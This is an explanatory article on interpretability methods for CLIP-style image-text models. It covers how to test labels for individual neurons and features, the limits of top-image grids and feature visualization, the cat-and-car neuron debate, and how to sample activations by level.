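# How to Test Claims About Individual Units in CLIP and Similar Image-Text Models

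## What is a unit in an image-text model, and what can be claimed about it?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), announced by OpenAI in January 2021, is a neural network that scores how well text fits an image. It is the best-known contrastive image-text model. These models learn to give matching images and captions similar vectors and mismatched ones dissimilar vectors. People use them to search and sort pictures, and engineers build them into chatbots that can answer questions about a photograph.

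Researchers often report that one small part of CLIP, such as a neuron, stands for something a person would recognise, like Spider-Man, Australia or happiness. A *unit* is any part of the network that yields one number per image or image patch, and that number is the unit's *activation*. A unit *fires* when its activation passes a stated threshold. Whether a unit stands for Spider-Man depends on what "stands for" means, and different meanings require quite different experiments.

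### How CLIP learns to match images with captions

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the model in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. CLIP then compares the two by cosine similarity, the measure that Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) define in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. If $\mathbf{u}=M_{\text{image}}(I)$ is the image encoder's vector for image *I*, and $\mathbf{v}=M_{\text{text}}(t)$ is the text encoder's vector for text *t*, then

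$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product of the two vectors, and the denominator divides out their lengths, so only their directions matter. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

Training proceeds in batches. For a batch of *N* pairs the model computes all *N* × *N* similarities, of which *N* belong to true pairs. Each image then poses a multiple-choice question: which of the *N* captions is its own? The model's probability for caption *j*, given image *i*, is

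$$p(t_j \mid I_i)=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(I_i,t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(I_i,t_k)/\tau)}$$

The learned temperature τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The loss penalises low probability on the right caption for each image and on the right image for each caption. Training uses no separate labels for the objects in a picture. The model can reduce the loss by detecting anything visible that helps identify the right caption, including brands, holidays, celebrities and printed words.

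The same comparison turns CLIP into a classifier. The user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the model picks the caption with the highest similarity to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

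An image's similarity scores with different captions can be close together. Suppose a photograph scores 0.27 with the dog caption and 0.21 with the cat caption. With τ at 0.01, the difference of 0.06 becomes 6 in the exponent, which makes "dog" about 400 times as probable as "cat". A shift of 0.01 in one similarity changes the odds by a factor of 2.7. An experimenter who alters a unit may therefore see a tiny change in similarity but a large change in the model's probabilities.

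### Neurons, channels, attention heads and learned features

Most claims about units concern the image encoder, which comes in two designs. One is the ResNet, a convolutional network. Each of its layers contains many channels, and each channel applies one learned detector at every position in the image, producing a grid of numbers. Researchers usually reduce this grid to one number per image, such as its maximum or average, and call the channel a neuron. In CLIP's ResNets, a final attention step pools the last layer's grids into a single vector, which the model compares with the caption's vector.

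A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a vector. It adds one more vector, the class token, which collects information about the whole image. In each layer, several attention heads move information between the vectors, and then a small network called an MLP block processes each vector separately. The neurons are in the middle of the MLP block, and each outputs one number for every patch and one for the class token. An attention head outputs a vector, so it is not a unit in the sense used here, though any single direction within its output is. Heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to a running total, and a linear projection of the class token's final total gives the image vector.

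Neurons are convenient because the architecture supplies them ready-made, but many are *polysemantic*: they respond to several concepts that appear unrelated. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a common remedy. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard form. For an activation vector **x**, the SAE computes

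$$\mathbf{h}=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{h}\|_1$. The first term rewards a faithful copy of **x**. The second pushes most entries of **h** to zero. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. Each entry of **h** is a unit, and researchers label it just as they would a neuron. Nothing guarantees that a concept of interest will be among the learned features, as Cirillo and colleagues point out.

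In *ablation*, the experimenter intervenes in the network instead of only observing it, replacing a component's output and measuring what changes downstream. The replacement may be zero, the component's average over a dataset (mean-ablation), or the value it took on a different input. The choice matters because setting a unit to zero when its normal value is far from zero may disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to any concept.

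### The models in use in 2026

OpenAI's original weights are still heavily used. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, showed 28.8 million downloads for one version, CLIP ViT-L/14, at the end of April 2026, and 33 million in a May listing. Related specialised models are also in use, with April figures of 2.4 million for FashionCLIP and 831,000 for BiomedCLIP. Download counts measure use only roughly because they include a lot of automated traffic.

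Google's SigLIP family is the main successor to CLIP. SigLIP is trained to classify each image-text pair independently as a match or a mismatch, whereas CLIP is trained to pick the correct match from several options (*Person Re-ID in 2025*, 2026). In August 2026, the model page for Google's *SigLIP 2 So400m* showed about 800,000 downloads in a month. This is far below CLIP's figure, but SigLIP has become a common starting point for the visual part of chatbots. According to *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026), Kimi 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL both build on the SigLIP method. Yang, Tang and colleagues note in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) that the choice of encoder substantially affects such a chatbot's performance, because the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model.

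Researchers can test other models to find out whether a finding is peculiar to one. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) compares CLIP and SigLIP 2 with OpenCLIP, ALIGN, FLAVA and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which differ in training data and in some cases in training objective. But nearly all contrastive encoders now use a vision transformer, according to *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026). This is a difficulty for research on individual units, because the study that began it looked at ResNets.

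### The Spider-Man neuron

That study, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), was by Goh, Olah and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI. They examined the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models and focused on RN50x4, a mid-sized model with 2,560 neurons in that layer. They used three tools.

The simplest tool was to collect each neuron's *top images*, the few images in a dataset that activate it most. Another was feature visualization, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to increase a neuron's activation, until the image shows something like the neuron's ideal input. This works poorly when a neuron responds to several kinds of picture, because the result may mix them or show only one. The team therefore built a version that steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text. The last tool was to render English words as images and record which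 words activated each neuron most. The image encoder receives only pixels, so if a neuron responds to a picture of the word "spider", the encoder has learned, to some extent, to read.

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the Spider-Man neuron, number 244 in the layer, while looking through dataset examples. It responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costume, comics and drawings of the character, spiders and spider-themed icons, and the written word "spider". By contrast, a person-detecting neuron in InceptionV1, an earlier image classifier, responded to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn faces or to text.

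The range of inputs that neuron 244 responds to reminded the researchers of a famous result about the human brain. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from neurons in eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. One neuron in the hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to the letters of her name.

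The two similar findings rest on different evidence, and the older study was stricter in some respects. The neuroscientists first showed each patient about 94 varied pictures. Later that day, they showed three to eight different views of each person or thing whose picture had set off a response. Each set still included the original picture, so the second session was not a wholly fresh test, but most of its images were new. For each neuron, they measured how well its firing separated pictures of one individual from all the other pictures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Halle Berry neuron scored 0.99. The researchers repeated the calculation for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures and counted a neuron as invariant only if the real group scored higher than all 99.

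They also reported that, of the 993 units they recorded (some of them small clusters of cells that the electrodes could not tell apart), 132 responded to at least one picture and 51 passed the invariance test. Only eight responded selectively to both a person and that person's written name. A reader can see from these counts how rare the Halle Berry pattern was, but cannot tell from a gallery of striking CLIP neurons alone how rare such neurons are.

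Researchers can test a neuron in CLIP more thoroughly than one in a patient's brain. A session with a patient lasted about half an hour, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned that they had explored only "a tiny portion of stimulus space". They added that if such a short search could find an image that activated a cell, the cell probably responded to other things too. The same study's well-known "Jennifer Aniston" neuron, for example, also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. With CLIP, a researcher can test a neuron on millions of images, change one detail of a picture at a time, and switch the neuron off.

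Goh and colleagues cautioned that describing CLIP's neurons as "concept neurons", a term neuroscientists sometimes use, might lead people to overinterpret them. They preferred to think of a CLIP neuron as a visual version of a topic, responding most to one subject and more weakly to things associated with it. Their Barack Obama neuron also fires for Michelle Obama, and their "morning" neuron fires for pictures of breakfast. Not every concept has its own neuron, and most people whom CLIP recognises don't have one. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the work that CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the team could not find a San Francisco neuron.

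### Four claims in one label

A *label* is a word or phrase meant to describe what a unit responds to. A reader may take "Neuron 244 is a Spider-Man neuron" to mean that the neuron fires for Spider-Man, that it fires because of Spider-Man, that CLIP uses it to recognise Spider-Man, or that most of CLIP's neurons are like this.

"It fires for Spider-Man" is a statistical claim about images, and supporting it requires two numbers. P(concept | firing) is the share of images showing the concept among those that make the unit fire. P(firing | concept) is the share of images that make the unit fire among those showing the concept. If a dataset has 100 pictures of Spider-Man, and a neuron fires on 200 pictures, 90 of them of Spider-Man, then P(concept | firing) is 45% and P(firing | concept) is 90%. Both numbers should come from *held-out images*, which were not used to find the unit, choose its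 label or set the threshold. Neither number can be estimated from the top images, because the researcher picked them for their high activation and they leave out nearly everything else that makes the unit fire.

Even when a unit scores very well for a concept, it may be unclear what in the picture it responds to. Spider-Man usually appears with a red and blue suit, webs and comic-book drawing, and often with his printed name. To show that a unit fires *because of* a concept, an experimenter has to vary the concept while holding fixed the things that usually appear with it, or the reverse. In the 2005 study, the Halle Berry neuron fired when she was dressed as Catwoman but not for other images of Catwoman, which rules out the costume. Goh and colleagues describe an "angel" neuron in CLIP that also responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. The spelling looks like the link,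 but only a controlled comparison could confirm it. Written words are always a possible cause in CLIP, since typographic attacks can change its classification of an image just by adding text.

Whether the model *uses* the unit is a question about what happens after the unit fires. A neuron could track Spider-Man perfectly while the layers after it gave it almost no weight. Cirillo and colleagues draw the general line: observing activations is a good way to form hypotheses about causes, and testing them takes intervention. Goh and colleagues did some of this. They approximated the last steps of CLIP by a formula in which each caption assigns a weight to each image neuron,

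$$\mathrm{logit}=\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the neurons' activations, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the caption's vector and the logit is the model's score for the pair. They read off which neurons counted most towards captions such as "I feel jealous". Because they considered the approximation "somewhat extreme", they checked it for the emotions they presented: they fed the model a blank image, artificially raised the top neuron's activation, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. This is real causal evidence that the neuron *can* push the output in the expected direction. It does not tell us how much CLIP depends on that neuron when it looks at an ordinary photograph of a jealous person. For that, one would ablate the neuron on real images and see whether the score for the matching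 caption falls, and whether it falls further than the scores for other captions or than it does when one ablates some other neuron. The San Francisco case is a warning in the other direction, since CLIP evidently recognises the city by some means that no single neuron reveals.

The claim that *most units are like this* is about a population, so examples alone can't establish it, however many or good they are. Establishing it requires a random sample of units, a criterion for success that the researcher fixes before looking, and a report of the failures. Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet and judged 76% of them interpretable. Calling a neuron interpretable is a weaker claim than saying it stands for one concept in any of the senses above. The result also doesn't cover earlier layers, vision transformers or SAE features, which each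 need their own sample.

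## Why can a unit's strongest examples mislead?

Researchers usually introduce a unit by showing a grid of the images that activate it most strongly. The grid is quick to make and often suggests a sensible label, but it is weak evidence that the label is right. It can mislead for several unrelated reasons, so a researcher who guards against one can still be misled by another.

### What ten images leave out

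Suppose a unit fires on 10,000 images out of a million. The 300 strongest all show lighthouses, and the other 9,700 show harbours, chimneys and beaches but no lighthouses. A grid of the top ten images would contain only lighthouses, and most people would call this a lighthouse unit. But P(concept | firing) is 300 out of 10,000, or 3%. Someone who picked ten of the firing images at random would see no lighthouse about 74% of the time (0.97^10). A bigger grid hardly helps, since the top 100 images also all show lighthouses. Nor can we estimate P(firing | concept) from the grid. If the dataset has 6,000 lighthouse images, this unit fails to fire on 95% of them.

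Top images are also further from the ordinary case than one might guess. Goh and colleagues report that activations of CLIP's neurons tend to follow an exponential distribution in their tails. If that holds from the firing threshold upwards, the share of firing images that exceed the threshold by more than *x* is

$$P(\text{excess}>x \mid \text{firing})=e^{-x/s}$$

where *s* is the average excess. Half of the firing images exceed the threshold by less than 0.69*s*. The tenth strongest of 10,000 exceeds it by about 6.9*s*, ten times as much.

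A unit's strongest examples can mislead because some CLIP neurons do different things at different strengths. The East Africa neuron that Goh and colleagues studied fires most strongly for flags and country names, but its medium activations, which are much more common, seem to be mostly about people's ethnicity. The strongest examples can also miss a neuron's secondary roles. One neuron that responds most to question marks also helps CLIP represent "curious", and one that responds mainly to jails helps it represent "persecuted".

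One reason to focus on a unit's strongest examples is that later layers may depend mostly on strong activations, in which case the weak ones may not be worth explaining. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran raised its loss by only 2.9%, and neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. CLIP may or may not work this way. Even if it does, the top 3% of a million images is 30,000 images, and the grid shows only ten of them and none from the bottom 3%.

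### Ten images, several shared properties

Images that share one property generally share others. Ten photographs of piggy banks all show pigs, shiny ceramic objects and things to do with money. A unit that responds to any one of these could have the same ten photographs as its strongest examples. Goh and colleagues found a CLIP neuron that responds to piggy banks, and also to dollar signs and the words "price" and "cheap". "Money" therefore looks like a better label than "piggy bank", but nobody could have learned that from the piggy bank photographs alone. Another neuron responds to waste containers and words such as "trash", but also to necklaces, which is harder to explain.

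The choice of dataset affects which properties a unit's top images share. The best-known demonstration comes from BERT, a text-only language model from 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences from several datasets by how strongly they activated a given neuron, then looked for properties that the top sentences shared. In one dataset, the top sentences for neuron 221 seemed to be about the meanings of song titles. But among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the neuron's top sentences had nothing to do with song titles.

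Many neurons showed a convincing pattern within each dataset but a different one in another. Across four datasets, the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns, where a neuron with one stable meaning would show only one, according to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023).

This happens partly because each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and BERT places sentences from the same dataset near one another in its activation space. The top sentences for a neuron therefore tend to come from one part of a cluster. Sentences that close together resemble each other anyway, so they can share a theme that has little to do with the neuron. However, the team also found some directions in BERT's activation space that kept their meaning across datasets. They recommended running such experiments on more than one dataset.

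It would be easy to run a similar experiment on CLIP by ranking two or three unrelated image collections for the same neurons and having different people label each grid without seeing the others. This is especially relevant for researchers outside OpenAI. Goh and colleagues could use images from the same distribution as CLIP's training data, but OpenAI has not released that data, so everyone else has to rank some other collection. Every collection has ten top images for every unit, even if none of them activates it strongly. The top ten wildlife photographs for CLIP's Donald Trump neuron, for example, may well have something in common, such as yellow fur. Printing each image's activation beside it, on the same scale for all datasets, would help readers see that these photographs barely activate the neuron.

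### What the viewer and the author add

Someone has to look at the grid and say what the images have in common, and people are good at finding things in common. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, insulin, kiwifruit, shotguns and warships, which seem unrelated until one learns that Italy produces all of them. The essay offers this as a hopeful example of a neuron with a single meaning that researchers had missed. It is equally a warning, because Italy produces a great many things and a determined viewer could probably find some link of this kind for almost any handful of objects. Since it is easy to find a theme after seeing the images, the theme has to be tested by whether it predicts which *other* images will make the unit fire.

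The author then chooses which units to show. In a layer of 2,560 neurons, if one in fifty produced a striking grid by chance, the author would have about fifty to choose from. Goh and colleagues were fairly open about their choices. Their large diagram of neuron "families" shows selected neurons, each with the kind of visualization that illustrates it best. They chose the labels after looking at hundreds of stimuli that activated each neuron, which is far better than looking at ten.

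They also searched for the text that best matches a neuron by repeatedly changing a caption and keeping changes that raised its score. According to a note, they cherry-picked the captions they print for the emotion neurons from a set of 28. These include one beginning "omg!" for the shocked neuron and several about smiles for the happiness neuron. The captions look persuasive, but they illustrate what the search can produce at its best. Printing all 28, or a random handful, would have shown how it usually performs.

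### Images made to excite a unit

Feature visualization avoids some of these problems because it generates an image to excite the unit instead of ranking images from a dataset. In principle, it can also separate things that always appear together in photographs. For example, if whiskers are enough to excite a unit, the generated image can show whiskers without a cat.

Goh and colleagues call their steered version *faceted* feature visualization. To steer it towards faces, they trained a linear probe, which is a simple weighted sum, to tell photographs of faces from generic photographs using the activations of a lower layer. They then searched for the image *x* that maximises

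$$f(g(x))+w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

where *g(x)* is the list of lower-layer activations, *f* is the rest of the computation up to the neuron, and *w* is the probe's weights. The gradient ∇*f* gives the amount by which a small rise in each lower-layer activation would raise the neuron's activation, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. So the second term rewards face-like activations, but only insofar as they help to excite the neuron. A simpler bonus, *wᵀg(x)*, would reward a face even if the neuron ignored it, and the team found that it gave much worse images.

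A face in the finished picture comes partly from the experimenter's request for one, so it is poor evidence that the neuron responds mainly to faces. Comparing neurons under the same setting is more informative. If one produces a smile and another produces tears, the difference must come from the neurons. Goh and colleagues also found it hard to get feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models and could not say why.

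In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues studied image classifiers, not CLIP. They added small circuits to a network so that a unit's visualization showed an arbitrary picture, while the unit responded to photographs much as before. This works because images made by optimization look very different from photographs, so a network can process the two differently. The team also examined an unaltered network and found that, through much of it, the visualizations produced quite different activations from photographs of the same class. They also proved that a visualization can guarantee something about a unit's behaviour on other inputs only if the unit computes a very simple kind of function. A visualization is in effect one more top image, taken from a region where there are no photographs, and knowing where a function peaks tells you little about the rest of it.

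### The cat-and-car neuron

A neuron's label can be hard to settle even after years of attention, as with neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, Google's image classifier from 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described it as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", a phrase quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things. It also became an argument for *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network short of neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones because those concepts rarely interfere with each other. Polysemanticity and superposition are different ideas, as the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses, and a neuron may be polysemantic for some other reason.

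In their 2021 CLIP paper, Goh and colleagues returned to this neuron and considered whether it responds to some feature that cats and cars share, such as eyes that look like headlights. They rejected this explanation because feature visualization produced a coherent cat's head, "whiskers and all", and also the chrome and corners of a car. Whiskers would not matter to a unit that detected only a shared shape. They concluded that the neuron detects "cat or car".

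Cammarata, who co-wrote both papers, changed his mind in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers had misread the classic evidence for polysemanticity and superposition. The newsletter thezvi quotes his account of returning to the grid of cats and cars, which he had seen hundreds of times, and spending a few seconds looking for one thing that the images might share. He decided it was a V shape, because a cat's face narrows to a point and so does the front of a car seen from an angle. He also reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this general kind, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share.

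Evidence from outside the original grid also supports the new reading. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and the pointed noses of bullet trains excite the neuron too, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't make it fire. The pool table is the best of these examples, because nobody who thought of the neuron as "cat or car" would have predicted it. The dobermann is hard to interpret. Its head is long and wedge-shaped, often with ears that stand up in points, so a person told only that the neuron detects pointed things might well have expected it to fire. Presumably the neuron responds only to a particular sort of V, which the label should specify.

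Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI...* reports. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that explaining some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. Cammarata has since moved a little towards the older view, if Head Topics is right about a 30 October revision. The revision reportedly says that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

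A controlled experiment could separate these readings. One would collect pictures of cats, cars and unrelated objects, each with and without the V shape, by choosing viewpoints or editing outlines. For each picture, let *V* be 1 if the shape is present and 0 if not, let *C* be 1 for a cat or car and 0 for anything else, and fit the neuron's activation *a* as

$$a=\beta_0+\beta_1V+\beta_2C+\beta_3VC+\varepsilon$$

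where ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. If the neuron detects V shapes as such, β₁ should be large and the next two coefficients near zero: a pool table will do as well as a cat. If it detects cats and cars as such, β₂ should be large and β₁ near zero, so that a curled-up cat makes it fire and a pool table doesn't. A large β₃ with the other two small would mean that it wants the V of a cat or car in particular, and the revised reading would fit a mixture of β₁ and β₃. It would be wise to fit cats and cars separately too, in case the shape matters for only one of them. The experimenter should define the V beforehand (its angle, size and orientation), and whoever sorts the pictures should not know how the neuron responded to them. Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that the dobermann was never a V.

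The size of the response also matters. The pool table may activate the neuron as strongly as a cat does, or only just enough to pass the threshold. If it only just passes, "cat or car" would still be a fair description of the strong activations.

One could also look at how later layers use the neuron. If detectors for many kinds of pointed objects draw on 4e:55, that supports the shape interpretation. The neuron looks more like two concepts sharing a unit if only cat and car detectors draw on it and they rely on other neurons to tell which of the two is present. Cammarata makes a similar argument about the other classic example from *Zoom In*, a car feature that seemed to be stored across several dog neurons. He says that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out.

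An example from a language model shows how looking at a unit's effect on the output can change its label. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author. The two seem unrelated, but the neuron contributes the word "John" to the output in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention John.

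Experiments probably couldn't settle all of the disagreement. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept. A comment under the superposition post gives entropy as an example. Someone who had never heard of entropy, and who noticed a quantity that rises in several unlike situations, including when two gases mix, might conclude that the quantity was polysemantic. Similarly, Cammarata found a neuron in a language model that fired on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali, and thought he finally had an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words. This example is stronger than the Italian one because anyone can decode an address and check.

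### CLIP's conjoined neurons

CLIP also has neurons that respond to odd mixtures of concepts. Goh and colleagues mention one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, one for "Christmas" and "ass", and one for actors and velociraptors. They call these neurons *conjoined*. The concepts seem to overlap superficially in one respect, often spelling, but each has its own pictures and associations. Unlike a V shape, the overlap doesn't cover everything the neuron responds to. A photograph of Philadelphia looks nothing like one of somebody called Philip. A conjoined neuron would therefore still respond to separate concepts, and the shared spelling would explain only how they came to share a neuron.

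Someone could also easily mislabel the neuron from a grid. If the Christmas pictures excite it slightly more than the other pictures it responds to, they could fill all ten places.

The paper suggests a few reasons why such neurons might exist. Early in training, CLIP may have been unable to tell the two words apart, and the neuron may have kept both meanings after the model learned to. The words may still be hard to distinguish in some cases, such as very large print. Or sharing a neuron may just be an efficient way to store concepts. The paper also doesn't rule out coincidence, since any two concepts could overlap in many ways. "Actor" is only two letter changes away from "raptor", but, as in the Italian example, somebody noticed the overlap only after seeing the pair.

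A fair test would start with a list of the concepts in each polysemantic neuron, made before anyone looks for links between them. A computer could then measure how many letter changes separate the words for concepts in the same neuron, shuffle the concepts between neurons thousands of times, and count how often the shuffled pairs are as close as the real ones. If they often are, coincidence is enough to explain the links.

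A more direct test would use copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Cammarata now thinks that most apparent polysemanticity arises through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to related things as it learns. He traces the idea to the 2021 CLIP paper. His example is a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If CLIP's Philip neuron developed in the same way, it should respond in early copies to the printed letters "Phili" in any word, and only in later copies to pictures of Philadelphia and the Philippines. If the pairing is a coincidence, we have no reason to expect the response to the letters to come first.

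## What does a unit do across the rest of its range?

A researcher can see what a unit does below its peak by sampling images from every activation level, including weak and negative ones. Goh and colleagues did this for three CLIP neurons, which they associated with Donald Trump, East Africa and mental illness. Their plots show what share of the images at each level belong to a category, such as pictures related to Trump, but not how often a picture of Trump makes the neuron fire.

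### Sampling by activation level

The method comes from *Curve Detectors* (2020), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, a study of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. The CLIP team adapted the procedure as follows:

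1. Run the neuron on images from the same distribution as CLIP's training data. Record each activation before the ReLU, to keep the negative values.
2. Divide the range, from the strongest inhibition to the strongest excitation, into bands of equal width.
3. Keep going through images until every band holds the same number. The extreme bands fill so slowly that this takes millions of images.
4. Give the images to a labeller who can't see the activations. The labeller picks out categories that stand out, with the team's hypothesis about the neuron in mind, and assigns each image to one.
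5. For each band, plot the share of images in each category.

Activations cluster around zero, so a random sample of a few hundred images would contain hardly any that strongly activate the neuron. Equal bands give rare activation levels as many images as common ones. The plots measure activation in standard deviations from zero because the raw scale is arbitrary. The neurons' activations have exponential tails, so values can reach 30 standard deviations or more.

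### Trump, East Africa and mental illness

The plot for the Trump neuron uses about 650 images. Of the images that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump. The neuron responds to photographs and caricatures of him and to campaign hats, and more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

Unexpectedly, images related to black and gay rights consistently produced strong negative activations, but the sample contained only four of them. To test the pattern on more images, the team searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten results for each without looking at their activations. These twenty images reliably produced activations of roughly −3 to −6. Rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. came out at −4 or lower, while a picture of several black teenagers with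 raised fists came out at −2.5.

Testing the pattern on new images was the right response to a surprising result, but the test had no comparison group. Twenty pictures of trade union marches or football crowds would have helped show whether civil rights imagery in particular inhibits the neuron, or whether any banners and crowds do. It is also unclear how much the inhibition matters. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a rainbow flag at −4 has the same effect on the next step of the network as an image just below zero. The inhibition could still matter if a rainbow flag next to Trump lowered the neuron's response to him.

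The team labelled more than 400 images for the East Africa neuron. The plot showed that flags, country names, maps, television networks and mobile phone companies produced some of the strongest activations, while medium activations were related to ethnicity. It was the first neuron the team had studied closely whose strong and medium activations differed so distinctly. Its name is a little puzzling because the word that activates it most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa.

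Goh and colleagues suggest that the neuron's activation may reflect how strong the evidence for a region is. Any picture of a person is weak evidence, whereas a flag is rarer but much more conclusive. If they are right, the activation measures the same thing throughout its range, and a picture containing both a flag and a person should activate the neuron more than either would alone. Whatever the explanation, somebody checking CLIP for bias could miss the response to ethnicity by looking only at the images that activate the neuron most.

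The mental illness neuron changes more gradually. Words for conditions and treatments, such as "depression" and "therapy", excite it most, along with insults such as "psycho". Drugs, sad or stressed faces and the names of negative emotions excite it less, and in the low to middle part of its range it responds to ordinary sadness. The most negative values come from exercise, sports and music events. "Mental illness" describes the top of this range well, but anyone using the neuron to find pictures about mental illness would need a high threshold to avoid including many pictures of people who just look unhappy.

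### Two shares that are easy to confuse

Suppose that 1,000 images out of ten million show some concept X. A unit fires on 200 images, and 180 of those show X. Then

$$P(X \mid \text{firing})=\frac{180}{200}=90\%,\qquad P(\text{firing} \mid X)=\frac{180}{1{,}000}=18\%$$

A plot by activation level would make this look like an excellent X unit, because nearly all the images in the firing bands show X. The unit misses 820 images of X, but these make up only 0.008% of the 9,999,800 images on which it doesn't fire. A labeller who looked at 100 of those images would have a 99% chance of seeing no X. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that when the category is rare, the neuron's misses are hard to see among the many other images with activations near zero.

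The original papers use different names for P(concept | firing). Goh and colleagues treat the neuron as a detector of the concept and call this quantity "precision", but *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) calls it "recall" because it treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.

A better way to estimate P(firing | concept) is to start with images of the concept and count how many make the unit fire. Goh and colleagues did something similar for eleven public figures. They searched Google Images for each person "giving a speech at a microphone", discarded photographs without a clear view of the face, and compared the typical activation for each person. Using the same phrase for everyone kept the setting roughly constant.

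But a search engine's top results for a person tend to be clear, typical pictures rather than a random sample, and the team's cleaning made them clearer still. The neuron might respond much less to Trump seen from behind, or as a small figure on a distant stage. The paper warns that images collected this way may be unrepresentative. Having people search a random part of the original dataset for the concept would give a fairer sample, although a rare concept would take a lot of labelling.

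### Restoring the real frequencies

Equal bands also give a misleading picture of what usually makes a unit fire. In this invented example, a unit fires on 10,000 images, and each band has about a tenth as many images as the one below it.

| Activation | Images in the dataset | Share showing the concept | Images showing the concept | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 9,000 | 5% | 450 | 3 |
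| 10–20 | 900 | 30% | 270 | 13 |
| 20–30 | 90 | 80% | 72 | 23 |
| 30–40 | 10 | 100% | 10 | 33 |

Averaging the four shares gives 54%. But only 802 of the 10,000 images show the concept, so P(concept | firing) is 8%. The correct calculation weights each band by the number of images it really contains:

$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{firing})=\frac{\sum_b N_b\,r_b}{\sum_b N_b}$$

Here $N_b$ is the number of images in band *b*, $r_b$ is the share of those images that show the concept, and the sums run over the firing bands. Counting $N_b$ requires no human labelling, so papers have little reason to leave these counts out.

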